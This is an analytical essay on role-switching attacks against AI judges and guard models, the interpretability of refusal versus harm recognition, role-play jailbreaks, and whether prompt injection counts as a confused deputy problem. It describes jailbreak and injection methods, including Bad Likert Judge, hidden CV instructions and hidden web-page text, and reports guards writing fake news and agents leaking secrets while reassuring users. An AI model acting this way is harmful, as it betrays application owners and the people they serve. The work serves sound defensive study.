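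Two of the ten models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. If these are shares of all 1,445 responses, that is about 197 and 160 replies. Young calls this failure "helpful mode" and considers it worse than failing to flag a harmful prompt, because the model writes harmful text that may not have existed before.

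These rates are less certain than they look, because a program identified the failures by looking for long, conversational replies, and Young confirmed only a sample by hand. A long reply is not necessarily harmful, and the study does not report how many of these replies followed harmful prompts. In a separate test of seven prompt formats, 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no readable verdict. This makes it more plausible that the model often did not act as a judge, but it does not show what the model wrote instead.

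In one printed example, Nemotron plays a customer service agent and starts processing a return. In another, it takes on an unrestricted persona and says it has no rules, but gives no dangerous information. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B writes a fake news story in which scientists find that coffee makes people immortal. The model stopped classifying in each example, but under the stricter definition only some of these replies would count as harmful text that a guard is meant to catch.

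Young also reports that the outputs included complete disinformation articles and step-by-step instructions. The set-up limited each reply to 128 new tokens, roughly 100 words of English, so any complete article must have been very short.

That limit still left room for an answer. The guards could write freely, and a separate program searched their replies for a verdict. An application that accepts only a fixed label would discard the rest of the reply before its users saw it. Young's percentages therefore measure how often these models stopped classifying under the test conditions. How often a deployed system would pass harmful text to an attacker depends on how it handles the guard's output.

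### How well the guards classified

Neither of the two models was among the best classifiers in the study. Nemotron classified 60.7% of all prompts correctly and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B 55.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, at 85.3%, and a community version of LlamaGuard had the lowest, at 38.0%.

Every model in Young's comparison was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, and Nemotron from 64.8% to 24.1%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts in training, but says the study cannot prove it.

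Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allows almost everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its score falls on the new set even if the new attacks are no harder to detect. This explains nearly all of the 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. It does not explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, whose detection of harmful prompts fell from about 90% to about a third.

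### Who set up the judging job

In Bad Likert Judge, the user sets up the judging task and then attacks it. No one else needs the grades, and the task is a pretext for getting the model to write. The model's developer did not assign this task but did train the model to refuse the harmful requests that the task disguises.

A guard model's developer sets its job, and the owner of an application relies on its verdicts. The person whose prompt it checks has no authority to change that job. If the guard answers the prompt instead of judging it, the owner loses the safety check, and the guard may also become a second source of harmful text.

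The instructions also reach the two kinds of model differently. A chat model in Bad Likert Judge receives every instruction from its user, whom it is supposed to help within limits. Young's guards followed requests inside the text they were meant to classify. This is close to prompt injection, as Young notes, because the guard treats text it should inspect as an instruction. The difference affects whose permission each model uses when it writes, and so how closely each case resembles a confused deputy.

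The two studies also differ in intent. Unit 42's researchers designed their messages to make a judging model write. Many of Young's prompts came from collections of jailbreaks aimed at chat models, and others were plain requests, so the guards often seem to have switched roles during a classification test without anyone trying to make them. A person who set out to cause the switch might succeed more often. Young's test does not estimate how often, since it used single messages and did not include attacks that develop over a conversation.

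### How useful the harmful text was

Neither study measured whether the harmful text would have helped anyone do harm. Unit 42's evaluator graded how specific and detailed the information was, but detailed instructions can still be wrong. Young's program checked only whether replies were long and conversational. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that harmful content alone does not make a jailbreak successful, and proposes checking each reply's accuracy and quality against a reference answer. These reference answers are hard to produce, partly because language models often refuse to write them.

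Researchers would also need to know what an attacker could find without the model. In its article on DeepSeek, Unit 42 says information about keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) and data-theft tools is easy to find online. The group worries that a model can collect this information and make it easy to use. Testing this would require comparing people who had the model's output with people who had only a search engine, which neither study did.

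The two studies also did not check whether the models could correctly judge the text they had just written. A chat model might grade its own output as harmful if given it as a new item, and a guard model might label its own answer "unsafe". Either result would show that the model could still tell harmful text from harmless text while writing harmful text.

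## Why a model can recognise harmful text and still write it

Some researchers have asked models both to judge a set of requests and to reply to them. *SDGO* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, identified 100% of a set of harmful requests but resisted only 21% of them when replying. Across the models in the study, the most prominent inconsistency was judging a request harmful and then complying with it.

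A single safe-or-unsafe score can't show that a model recognised a hazard and still helped. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) scores some responses twice, once for showing awareness of the hazard and once for withholding the help requested. A response that shows awareness but still helps counts as "informed compliance". Researchers have offered several explanations for such responses, and more than one may apply to the same model.

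### Separate signals for harm and refusal

As a model reads each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state and revises it in a series of layers. Researchers can compare the hidden states that different prompts produce. For example, they can subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

v = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can test whether this direction affects the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the hidden states while the model runs.

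In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They looked at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers. At the end of the request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so accepted harmful requests sat with accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

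Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the models to judge requests instead of answering them, replying "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In their slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No".

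A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is different from refusing, because a model that refuses declines to answer. The researchers accepted that the direction might work shallowly, by making the model produce words it has learned to use in refusals. If so, a grading task could weaken refusal just by requiring a reply that starts with different words.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Some prompts therefore succeeded without the model registering the harm.

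The harm signal returned once the model began to write, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. The refusal signal also recovered strongly for the first two attacks, but too late to change the reply. So a model can recognise harmful text while writing it, even when it did not recognise the harm in the prompt.

If failures come from a weak link between recognition and refusal, strengthening that link should reduce them. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful text activated the recognition and refusal directions together. Average attack success rates fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. But the training also included examples of explicit refusals, so the stronger link may not account for the whole improvement.

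Developers and attackers can also train a model to comply with requests that it still recognises as harmful. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined Llama and Qwen models trained to do this through reinforcement learning. The models reliably carried out harmful requests, yet still rated the same requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Models made compliant through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, mostly lost the ability to make these judgements.

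### Role-play and the start of the reply

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for the point where recognition stops leading to refusal. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B with four role-play settings. Average refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play, depending on the model and test set, and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

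The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then measured how much of the usual difference between the pair's hidden states remained under role-play:

score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

Here r is the average difference without role-play, δ is the difference with it, and the angle brackets measure how far δ extends along r. If r is 10 units long and δ extends 8 units along it, the score is 0.8.

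In the three models that allowed a full comparison, when role-play succeeded, scores were still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the assistant's reply. When the model refused despite the role-play, scores at those opening tokens were higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. During successful role-play, the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but much less of that distinction was present where the reply began.

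Chowdhury and colleagues edited the hidden states to test whether the weaker signal caused compliance, which these measurements alone do not prove. Restoring the lost difference at the start of the reply raised refusal to 100% in selected settings. Removing the corresponding signal from ordinary harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they calculated and tested the edits on the same requests.

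In a follow-up experiment on requests set aside for testing, the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama with outputs recorded when the prompt had no role-play scenario. Attention heads are components that carry information between tokens. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). The reverse swap, which put outputs recorded with the scenario into prompts without it, raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads are probably not the whole mechanism.

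One edit, which countered the effect of adding a scenario, reduced harmful compliance by about 13 to 72 points across the four models, but it also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit made the models refuse much more in general, rather than only restoring the link between recognising harm and refusing.

The initial comparison removed a short system message from the role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen, which could have affected their results. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply. None of these experiments used a role-switching attack. Taking the same measurements during a grading task would show whether the task weakens the signal at the same point.

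### Using and mentioning harmful words

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who sends a neighbour the message "I will burn your house down" uses the sentence to make a threat. A police officer who copies the same sentence into a report mentions it without threatening anyone.

A judging model has to handle harmful words as the officer does, so it cannot refuse whenever they appear. An application that treated every refusal as a verdict of "unsafe" would mislabel some harmless texts, because models also refuse harmless requests, and it would get no grade or reason. Developers therefore need refusal to depend partly on what someone asks the model to do with a text.

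Role-switching attacks may also work because a model has learned to refuse requests to write harmful text, but hasn't learned to refuse the same writing when it appears to be part of an assessment.

The distinction between use and mention gives less protection for some kinds of text than for others. A threat quoted in a police report loses its force, but working instructions remain usable when quoted. A judge that writes dangerous instructions as an illustration has only mentioned them, but a reader can still follow them.

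*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) provides evidence that a model's response to harmful material depends on the task it is given. Researchers gave models harmless tasks involving harmful material. When they asked for a safety check first, harmful responses became less common in every model and fell below 5% in several, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models' verdicts then matched their actions in more than 93.5% of cases. The study suggests that models often complete such tasks without first recognising what the material is.

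That consistency contrasts with the gap between judging and replying in *SDGO*. This may be because a verdict given before the reply becomes part of the text the model continues from, whereas a verdict in a separate conversation cannot affect the reply. However, *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that identified a risk in their reasoning and then overrode that judgement in their answers.

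Chowdhury and colleagues tested a related distinction in Llama, between instructions to carry out an activity and instructions to analyse it. They took the outputs of selected attention heads from the first kind of prompt and inserted them into the second. Harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points, which fits the idea that an analytical task weakens refusal. However, swapping outputs between differently worded analysis instructions also changed compliance, so the result may depend more on the wording than on the kind of task.

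### Repeating a text instead of classifying it

*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) gave early evidence that the same model handles harmful text differently depending on its task. The paper compared two ways to detect harm in text that a language model had already written. One asked the model whether the text was harmful. The other, PARDEN, asked the model to repeat the text and treated a refusal as a sign of harm.

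The researchers detected refusals by scoring the word overlap between the repetition and the original from 0 to 1. Harmless texts scored 0.946 on average and harmful ones 0.435. Raising the cut-off between the two groups catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

| Model doing the checking | Texts | Classification: harmful caught / harmless flagged | Repetition: harmful caught / harmless flagged |
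|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Replies to harmful instructions | 90% / 24.8% | 90% / 2.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | Threats, insults and similar text | 69.2% / 2.7% | 90% / 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Replies to harmful instructions | 90% / 94.8% | 90% / 100% |

At the Llama 2 settings, classification would wrongly flag about 248 of 1,000 harmless replies, and repetition about 20. Across all possible cut-offs, the chance of ranking a random harmful text as more suspicious than a random harmless one rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

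Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. Developers had trained these models to refuse harmful requests but not to label harmful text. A request to repeat something dangerous was more like the requests in that training than a request for a label was. When asked for a label, the models sometimes said they needed more context instead of giving one.

Mistral 7B lacked this refusal training, and repetition did not work for it, which supports the view that PARDEN relied on learned refusals. The result does not show that Mistral recognised the harm and repeated the text anyway, because its classifications were almost useless too.

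Later results do not support a general rule that models detect harm better by repeating text than by judging it. In *SDGO*, Qwen2.5 identified harmful requests perfectly but resisted them poorly. The two studies tested different things, since PARDEN gave the model a finished text without the prompt that produced it, while the model in *SDGO* had to respond to a request. Newer models may also have had more practice at classification. Zhang and colleagues had suggested training models in both formats.

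A model's hidden states can also contain a harm signal that its stated verdict doesn't reflect. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that read this signal directly instead of prompting the model for a label. Using Qwen2's hidden states, it was 75% accurate on harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. The better way to find harm thus depends on the model, its training and the text it reads, and the PARDEN figures are best treated as a result about models from 2023.

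### Inferring a role from style

A model may also write harmful text because it mistakes text it should judge for a request it should answer. Ye and colleagues developed "role probes" to measure this kind of mistake.

To train the probes, the researchers placed each passage of ordinary web text under five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's hidden states, giving a probability for each role at each token. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the classifier could not learn what users or tools usually sound like.

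The researchers first applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when it had the correct tags, 83% when it had no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was under user tags. The style of the text was enough to produce the same result, even when the tags contradicted it.

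They found a similar pattern when they put real users' messages under tool tags in four models.

| Model | Probability of "user" under correct tag | Probability of "user" under tool tag | Probability of "tool" under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

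Ye and colleagues also tested an attack that adds text in the style of a model's own reasoning to a user message or tool result. When they reworded this text to remove the style but keep the argument, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10% and the average reasoning probability fell from 79% to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning probability to 90% in the group with the highest.

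The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewording can change more than style, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of style, but the probe results and the success rates support the same conclusion.

These experiments concern message roles, not the evaluator and generator roles, and the researchers did not apply their probes to judging models. They are relevant here because a guard model often has to classify text that sounds like a user's request. If the guard infers the source from style, it may respond to the request. Placing the text in a user message could make this more likely, because the tag would then match the style.

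Role confusion therefore plausibly explains why some guards in Young's study answered prompts instead of classifying them. It explains less about Bad Likert Judge, where every instruction actually came from the user. Researchers could test the idea by applying role probes to a guard model. If confusion is the cause, the probes should assign higher user probabilities to prompts that the guard answers than to similar prompts that it classifies.

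### Habits from chat training

Young offers a different explanation for the guards that answered. Developers often build a guard model by further training a general-purpose assistant to classify text. Young suggests that this training may not fully replace the assistant's tendency to answer, and that certain prompts bring it back. A model trained as a classifier from the start might be less vulnerable.

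Chat training may have caused the failures, but Young's study cannot establish this because it compared finished products from several companies, and those products differed in many ways besides their starting point.

A direct test would compare a pretrained language model with a chat assistant made from it. Researchers would train both to classify the same prompts, using the same labels and amount of training, and repeat this several times to allow for chance. They would then give the two resulting guards new prompts and count how often each one answered instead of classifying. The format of the new prompts should match the training format, because Nemotron often failed to give a readable verdict when Young varied it.

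If the hypothesis is right, the guard built from the assistant should answer more often than the other guard, and more classification training should reduce the difference. If both guards answer equally often, chat training is probably not the main cause. The guards may instead have learned to answer during pretraining, since answers often follow questions in ordinary text.

### The gap between checking and producing

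All these explanations concern models that can write the harmful text. A judge does not always need that ability, because checking something can be easier than producing it. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 alone may take many attempts.

Safety classification doesn't always require a full check. A guard model can recognise a request for help with a weapon from the request's subject and purpose, without being able to describe how to build the weapon or check whether a set of instructions would work.

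Young's results give some indirect support for using smaller judges. Google's ShieldGemma-2B, with about 2 billion weights, classified 62.4% of prompts correctly, compared with 54.7% for the 9-billion-weight version. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for the 8-billion-weight version.

These differences come partly from the large share of harmful prompts in the test, which favours a guard that flags more of everything. When harmful and harmless prompts are weighted equally, the two LlamaGuard models nearly tie, at about 61% for the small one and 60% for the large one. ShieldGemma's small version still leads its large one, by about 70% to 64%. The small guard was at least as accurate as the large one in both pairs, although Young did not test how well any of them could write dangerous text.

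Some verdicts require more knowledge than others. A judge may need expertise to spot a dangerous request disguised as routine professional work, or to decide whether technical instructions are correct. A reference answer can reduce that need in some tasks, such as marking a pupil's arithmetic. How much dangerous ability a developer can leave out of a judge therefore depends on the verdicts it has to give. A judge built only to recognise dangerous text could know much less than a model able to write it, so an attacker who moved that judge into the generator role would get less useful text. A general-purpose chat model lacks this protection because it uses the same weights to judge and to write.

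## Whether role switching is a confused deputy problem

Nobody appears to have published a full argument that role-switching attacks are a confused deputy problem. Its parts exist in separate work on access control, prompt injection and agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. Put together, they give an argument with four premises:

1. The model acts for at least two principals.
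2. The evaluator role gives the model a licence to handle harmful material, and the person making the request has no such licence.
3. That person chooses what the model applies the licence to.
4. The model cannot mark which principal's authority it is using.

If all four hold, a model that writes what it was meant to judge uses one party's permission for another party's purpose, as Hardy's compiler did when it overwrote the billing file. The table below compares the compiler with a model that screens posts for a message board.

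| Part of the problem | Tymshare's compiler | A model that screens posts |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Tymshare and the customer | The model's developer and the board's owner |
| Attacker | The customer | A stranger who submits a post |
| Authority | A licence to write files in one directory | Permission to read harmful posts and comment on them |
| Designation | A file name | Wording that sets the subject and form of the reply |
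| Misuse | Overwriting the billing records | Writing a new harmful text |

The comparison is weakest on authority and designation. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, and the file name referred to a file that already existed. With a language model, it isn't clear that anything checks the model's authority, or that the attacker's text refers to something that already exists.

### More than one principal

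OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, supports the claim that a model has several principals. It includes root-level rules as well as defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that covers OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users. A model in a plain chat therefore has at least two principals, the user and OpenAI, even if the prompt doesn't mention OpenAI.

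A critic could reply that the user is the only principal in a chat, so an attack there is a jailbreak and not a deputy failure. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguished it from jailbreaking in a March 2024 post, now in the series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). Prompt injection requires an application that joins its developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text from someone else, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. By that test, Bad Likert Judge in a bare chat is a jailbreak. It is prompt injection when a guard model follows instructions in the text it should label, because the owner's instructions and the stranger's text share a prompt.

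Willison's test sorts attacks by how the text reaches the model, whereas the confused deputy problem concerns whose authority the model uses. One attack can therefore be both a jailbreak and a deputy failure. The principal whose authority is misused also doesn't have to be present. Tymshare's staff had set up the compiler's licence and the statistics file beforehand, so none of them were involved when the customer ran the compiler. Similarly, a developer trains the model before a chat and doesn't have to take part in it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* even limits the term "confused deputy" to requests that come openly from a logged-in user.

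Guard models also complicate the premise. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies Hardy's two masters in a coding agent as the person who installed it and whatever remote file or tool description it last retrieved. But whoever wrote a retrieved file is not a master in Hardy's sense. Tymshare's customer had a right to run the compiler and name an output file, while a stranger whose post a guard model screens has no right to instruct the guard.

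The guard still has two principals, its developer and the board's owner, but the attacker is neither of them. The same is true of forged web requests, where the attacker's page has no authority over the victim's browser. The premise holds unless it requires the attacker to be one of the principals.

### A licence that the requester lacks

OpenAI has published something close to the licence in the second premise. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models may not generate "restricted" content, such as hazardous information, but they may transform it if a user supplies it, for example by translating a dangerous document. They may neither generate nor transform "prohibited" content, meaning sexual content involving minors.

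Many models behave roughly as if they had a licence to handle text but not to create it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* tested nine models on 1,357 harmful texts, each paired with nine ordinary tasks. Translation led to a harmful response for 51.2% of the texts on average. Qwen3 responded harmfully on about four of the nine tasks per text, and Llama 3 on about 0.2. Tasks that relied mostly on the supplied text produced more harmful responses than tasks that relied on the model's own knowledge, which fits such a licence.

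The researchers consider this behaviour a failure, noting that a professional code of ethics requires human translators to refuse material such as weapon-making instructions. None of the nine tasks involved giving a verdict, so the study is only indirect evidence about the evaluator role.

Another part of the premise, that the requester lacks the licence, is doubtful in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's rule applies to the task, so any user may ask for a translation or a grade. The user lacks permission to obtain new harmful text, but the evaluator role does not give the model permission to produce it either. The word "handle" obscures this because it covers both reading and writing. The licence in the Tymshare case, by contrast, did cover the billing file.

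A defender of the argument could say that the judge's permissions are too broad in practice. A judge has to explain its verdicts and sometimes illustrate them, and nobody has specified where explanation ends and new harmful text begins. Even so, a role-switched model fails by misapplying its rule, which is narrower than the overly broad rule that Tymshare's system followed exactly.

There may also be no privilege for the attacker to misuse. The operating system would have blocked the compiler's write if the compiler had lacked permission, but a language model contains no such check, only learned tendencies to refuse.

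One answer is that permissions can exist without a mechanism to enforce them. A clerk who may open patients' records only to prepare bills breaks that rule by reading a neighbour's record for another reason, even if the filing cabinet has no lock. But this shows only that the model broke a rule. A confused deputy must also hold the authority it misuses, and *Proof-of-Continuity* states this condition explicitly. At Tymshare, the licence gave the compiler both the permission and the power to write to the file. In a language model the two are separate, because the power to write harmful text comes from the weights and any permission to write it comes from the developer's policy.

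The objection therefore succeeds when the attacker gains only the model's ability to write, but not when the model holds something that another system protects, such as access to a database or the power to approve an application.

### Applying the formal condition

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* states this requirement precisely. It represents permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) is in R if a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when a logged-in user leads an agent to access a target for which

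(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. If the agent answers, it is using its own permissions when it should be using the employee's.

Whether role switching meets the condition depends on what counts as the target. If the target is the new harmful text, the user isn't allowed to have it, but the model isn't allowed to write it either, so the second half of the condition fails. Under the framework, this case is a jailbreak. If O is the set of objectives that the agent may pursue and o<sub>0</sub> is the objective of the user's request, the request is a jailbreak when o<sub>0</sub> ∉ O. Some objectives, such as making a biological weapon, are outside O no matter who asks.

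The target could instead be the hazardous knowledge that the model draws on when it judges. The condition would hold if someone applying the framework added this knowledge to R as a separate item that the model may use and the user may not. But the framework's items are things such as users, tools, files and databases, and ordinary software can control access to each of these. It cannot let a model use part of its weights for grading while preventing it from using the same part for writing.

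System prompts meet the condition much more naturally. The model has to read the application builder's confidential instructions, but the user is not allowed to see them. The framework classifies system prompt leakage as prompt injection because the user's request conflicts with the builder's instructions, but the leak also meets both parts of its confused deputy condition. Bad Likert Judge did worst on system prompt leakage, the task that most resembles Hardy's case, failing on five of six models.

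### Choosing what the licence applies to

Karp's short definition of a confused deputy is one that uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designates. In Bad Likert Judge, the user sets the subject, form and level of detail of the harmful text, so the user clearly designates something. However, that text does not exist until the model writes it, whereas a file name refers to a file that exists before the request.

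This leads to the objection that the harm comes from disclosing information, not from acting on a resource. But a deputy failure can consist only of disclosing information, as in the salary example. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes another such case as a confused deputy. Its test agent previewed web pages automatically, and instructions planted in a page's hidden description led it to send confidential data from its prompt to the attacker in about 89% of 480 runs, often while giving the user a harmless summary. In both cases, though, the information was a specific secret that the deputy could access and the attacker could not.

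Attackers can often produce harmful text without a model. Under the formal test by Rajani and colleagues, there is no attack if the attacker could have produced the same result without the deputy. Almost anyone can write a hateful message, so getting a model to write one breaks its developer's rules but does not count as an attack. Getting detailed technical instructions might count, but only if the attacker could not have found or written them independently. The test also compares single results, so it does not capture the difference between writing one hateful message and producing thousands with little effort.

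Specialists disagree about the limits of the definition even for files. In the mailing list discussion *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025), Karp described a user, Alice, who asks Bob's service which of her files to update. Bob names the wrong file, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. Gernot Heiser called Bob a "malicious trustee", and another participant said that Alice could not be a deputy because she was acting for herself. Karp thought the case had the essential feature because one party designated the file and the other wrote to it.

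Mike Stay gave a broader account of the confused deputy problem in the same discussion, in which Alice wants some condition to stay true of her files and Bob's input leads her to break it. A role-switching attack fits this account well, because the owner relies on the model to return only assessments and the attacker's text leads it to return something else. Stay also warned that giving Bob capabilities to the right files would not protect the condition unless the capabilities also checked it.

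Role switching can be compared to a confused deputy problem by a strict or a loose standard. Under the strict standard, the attacker directs the use of a permission that the deputy has and the attacker lacks. Under the loose standard, the attacker's input only has to make the deputy break a condition that someone else relies on.

### Marking whose authority is in use

Jonathan Shapiro, a specialist in capability systems, thinks Karp's definition needs a second step. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a thread Miller started, Shapiro wrote that the deputy cannot connect the permission it means to use with the resource it is using. Miller clarified that this describes systems without capabilities.

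A language model's output cannot record such a connection, because nothing in its tokens marks which principal they are for. A sentence that illustrates a dangerous message looks the same whether it helps the owner understand a verdict or gives an attacker what they wanted. A model can write in its reasoning that it is grading for the owner, but that statement is just more text, and nothing forces the answer to be consistent with it.

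The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so once Tymshare added the "switch hats" call, a programmer could insert the right request into each piece. A language model has no corresponding places for such a call, because it judges and writes with the same computation.

Lan and colleagues point out another difference. In the traditional problem, it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, but in their attack it is unclear "what the principal intended". The latter describes Bad Likert Judge well. The model could correctly attribute every message to the user and still misjudge whether a request for text was part of the grading task, so reliable labels for the source of each message would not settle that question. Such labels would help a guard model more, because it has to distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's text.

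*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from the operating-system case. An agent's decisions depend on the prompt and are partly random. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives inside ordinary content, such as an email, rather than as an explicit command to a program.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and an email in the inbox contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the user allowed only reading. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request came from an email. This is a confused deputy in the strict sense, because the agents have permission to pay and the email's author does not. Role-switching attacks share the first and third differences,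 but they don't need a chain of services.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has drawn a stronger conclusion about prompt injection. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued in December 2025 that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". (The NCSC belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ and withholds most staff surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.)

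David C begins with SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the data separate so that the database never treats it as commands. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model handles them the same way. Training the model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that the traditional confused deputy problem has a fix and the language model's version does not, so designers should reduce the likelihood of attacks and the harm they do.

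David C gives only "a good chance" that no complete defence will arrive, so the NCSC's argument is a forecast and not a proof. It also uses "confused" differently from capability researchers. David C means a model that mistakes data for instructions, whereas Hardy's compiler made no such error. The argument therefore supports the claim that a model cannot reliably keep its principals apart, but it does not show that every such failure is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

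Capabilities are still useful around a model, because ordinary software can control which files and tools an agent may use. David C recommends such safeguards, along with a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers could use only the tools that strangers may use.

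The rule is less effective against role switching. A judge without tools still has the same weights, and an attacker who wants harmful text needs only those. The classical fix is therefore harder to apply to a chatbot that both judges and writes than to an agent whose worst possible action is a payment.

### Four cases

The premises give different results for different cases.

| Case | Permission at stake | What the requester controls | Fit |
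|---|---|---|---|
| A user sets up a grading task and then asks for examples | To grade harmful text | The subject and detail of new text | Loose |
| A guard model answers the prompt it should label | To read any prompt and label it | The subject of the answer | Loose |
| A CV tells a screening model to approve it | To approve applicants | The verdict on that CV | Strict |
| A moderation team asks for harmful examples to train a filter | To obtain harmful text for that purpose | The subject and type of text | No attack if the team has permission |

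The grading task in the first row is the general form of Bad Likert Judge. The user and developer are separate principals, the user directs the output, and the model cannot mark which parts of its reply serve the user and which serve the developer. But the user already has permission to request grades, and the model has no permission to write new harmful text. The case fits only Stay's broader account, and the framework's definition of a jailbreak describes it more precisely.

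A guard that answers prompts instead of labelling them is somewhat closer to a confused deputy, because the owner's authority is clearly separate from the stranger's text. The stranger has no right to change the guard's job or use it as a writer. Some guards are fully able to write, since *LLM Self Defense* (2023) proposed a filter that could be another copy of the model whose replies it checks. But the owner gave the guard permission only to label prompts, so it has no permission to answer them that the stranger could misuse. The guard would strictly be a confused deputy if it also held something protected, such as confidential moderation rules, and revealed it.

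This failure doesn't require an attacker. Willison describes a chatbot that began answering as a witty gerbil because it had retrieved software documentation containing an example instruction to do so. Some of Young's guards may have switched roles in a similar way. The formal conditions for a confused deputy don't include bad intentions either, so an accidental switch doesn't weaken the comparison.

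In an example from David C's article, a recruiter asks a model to score whether applicants meet the requirements, and one applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the system acts on the model's answer, the model has a power that the applicant lacks, and the applicant's instruction controls how the model uses it. This meets every condition in *Proof-of-Continuity*. An honest CV can also lead to an approval, but it does so by giving evidence that the applicant meets the recruiter's criteria, whereas the hidden text replaces those criteria with an instruction to approve.

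Karp's definition fits the CV attack less well, because the recruiter chose which document the model should assess and the applicant controlled only the verdict. Capabilities do not stop this type of attack. The framework classifies it as an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from an unauthorised source and the action does not serve the recruiter's task.

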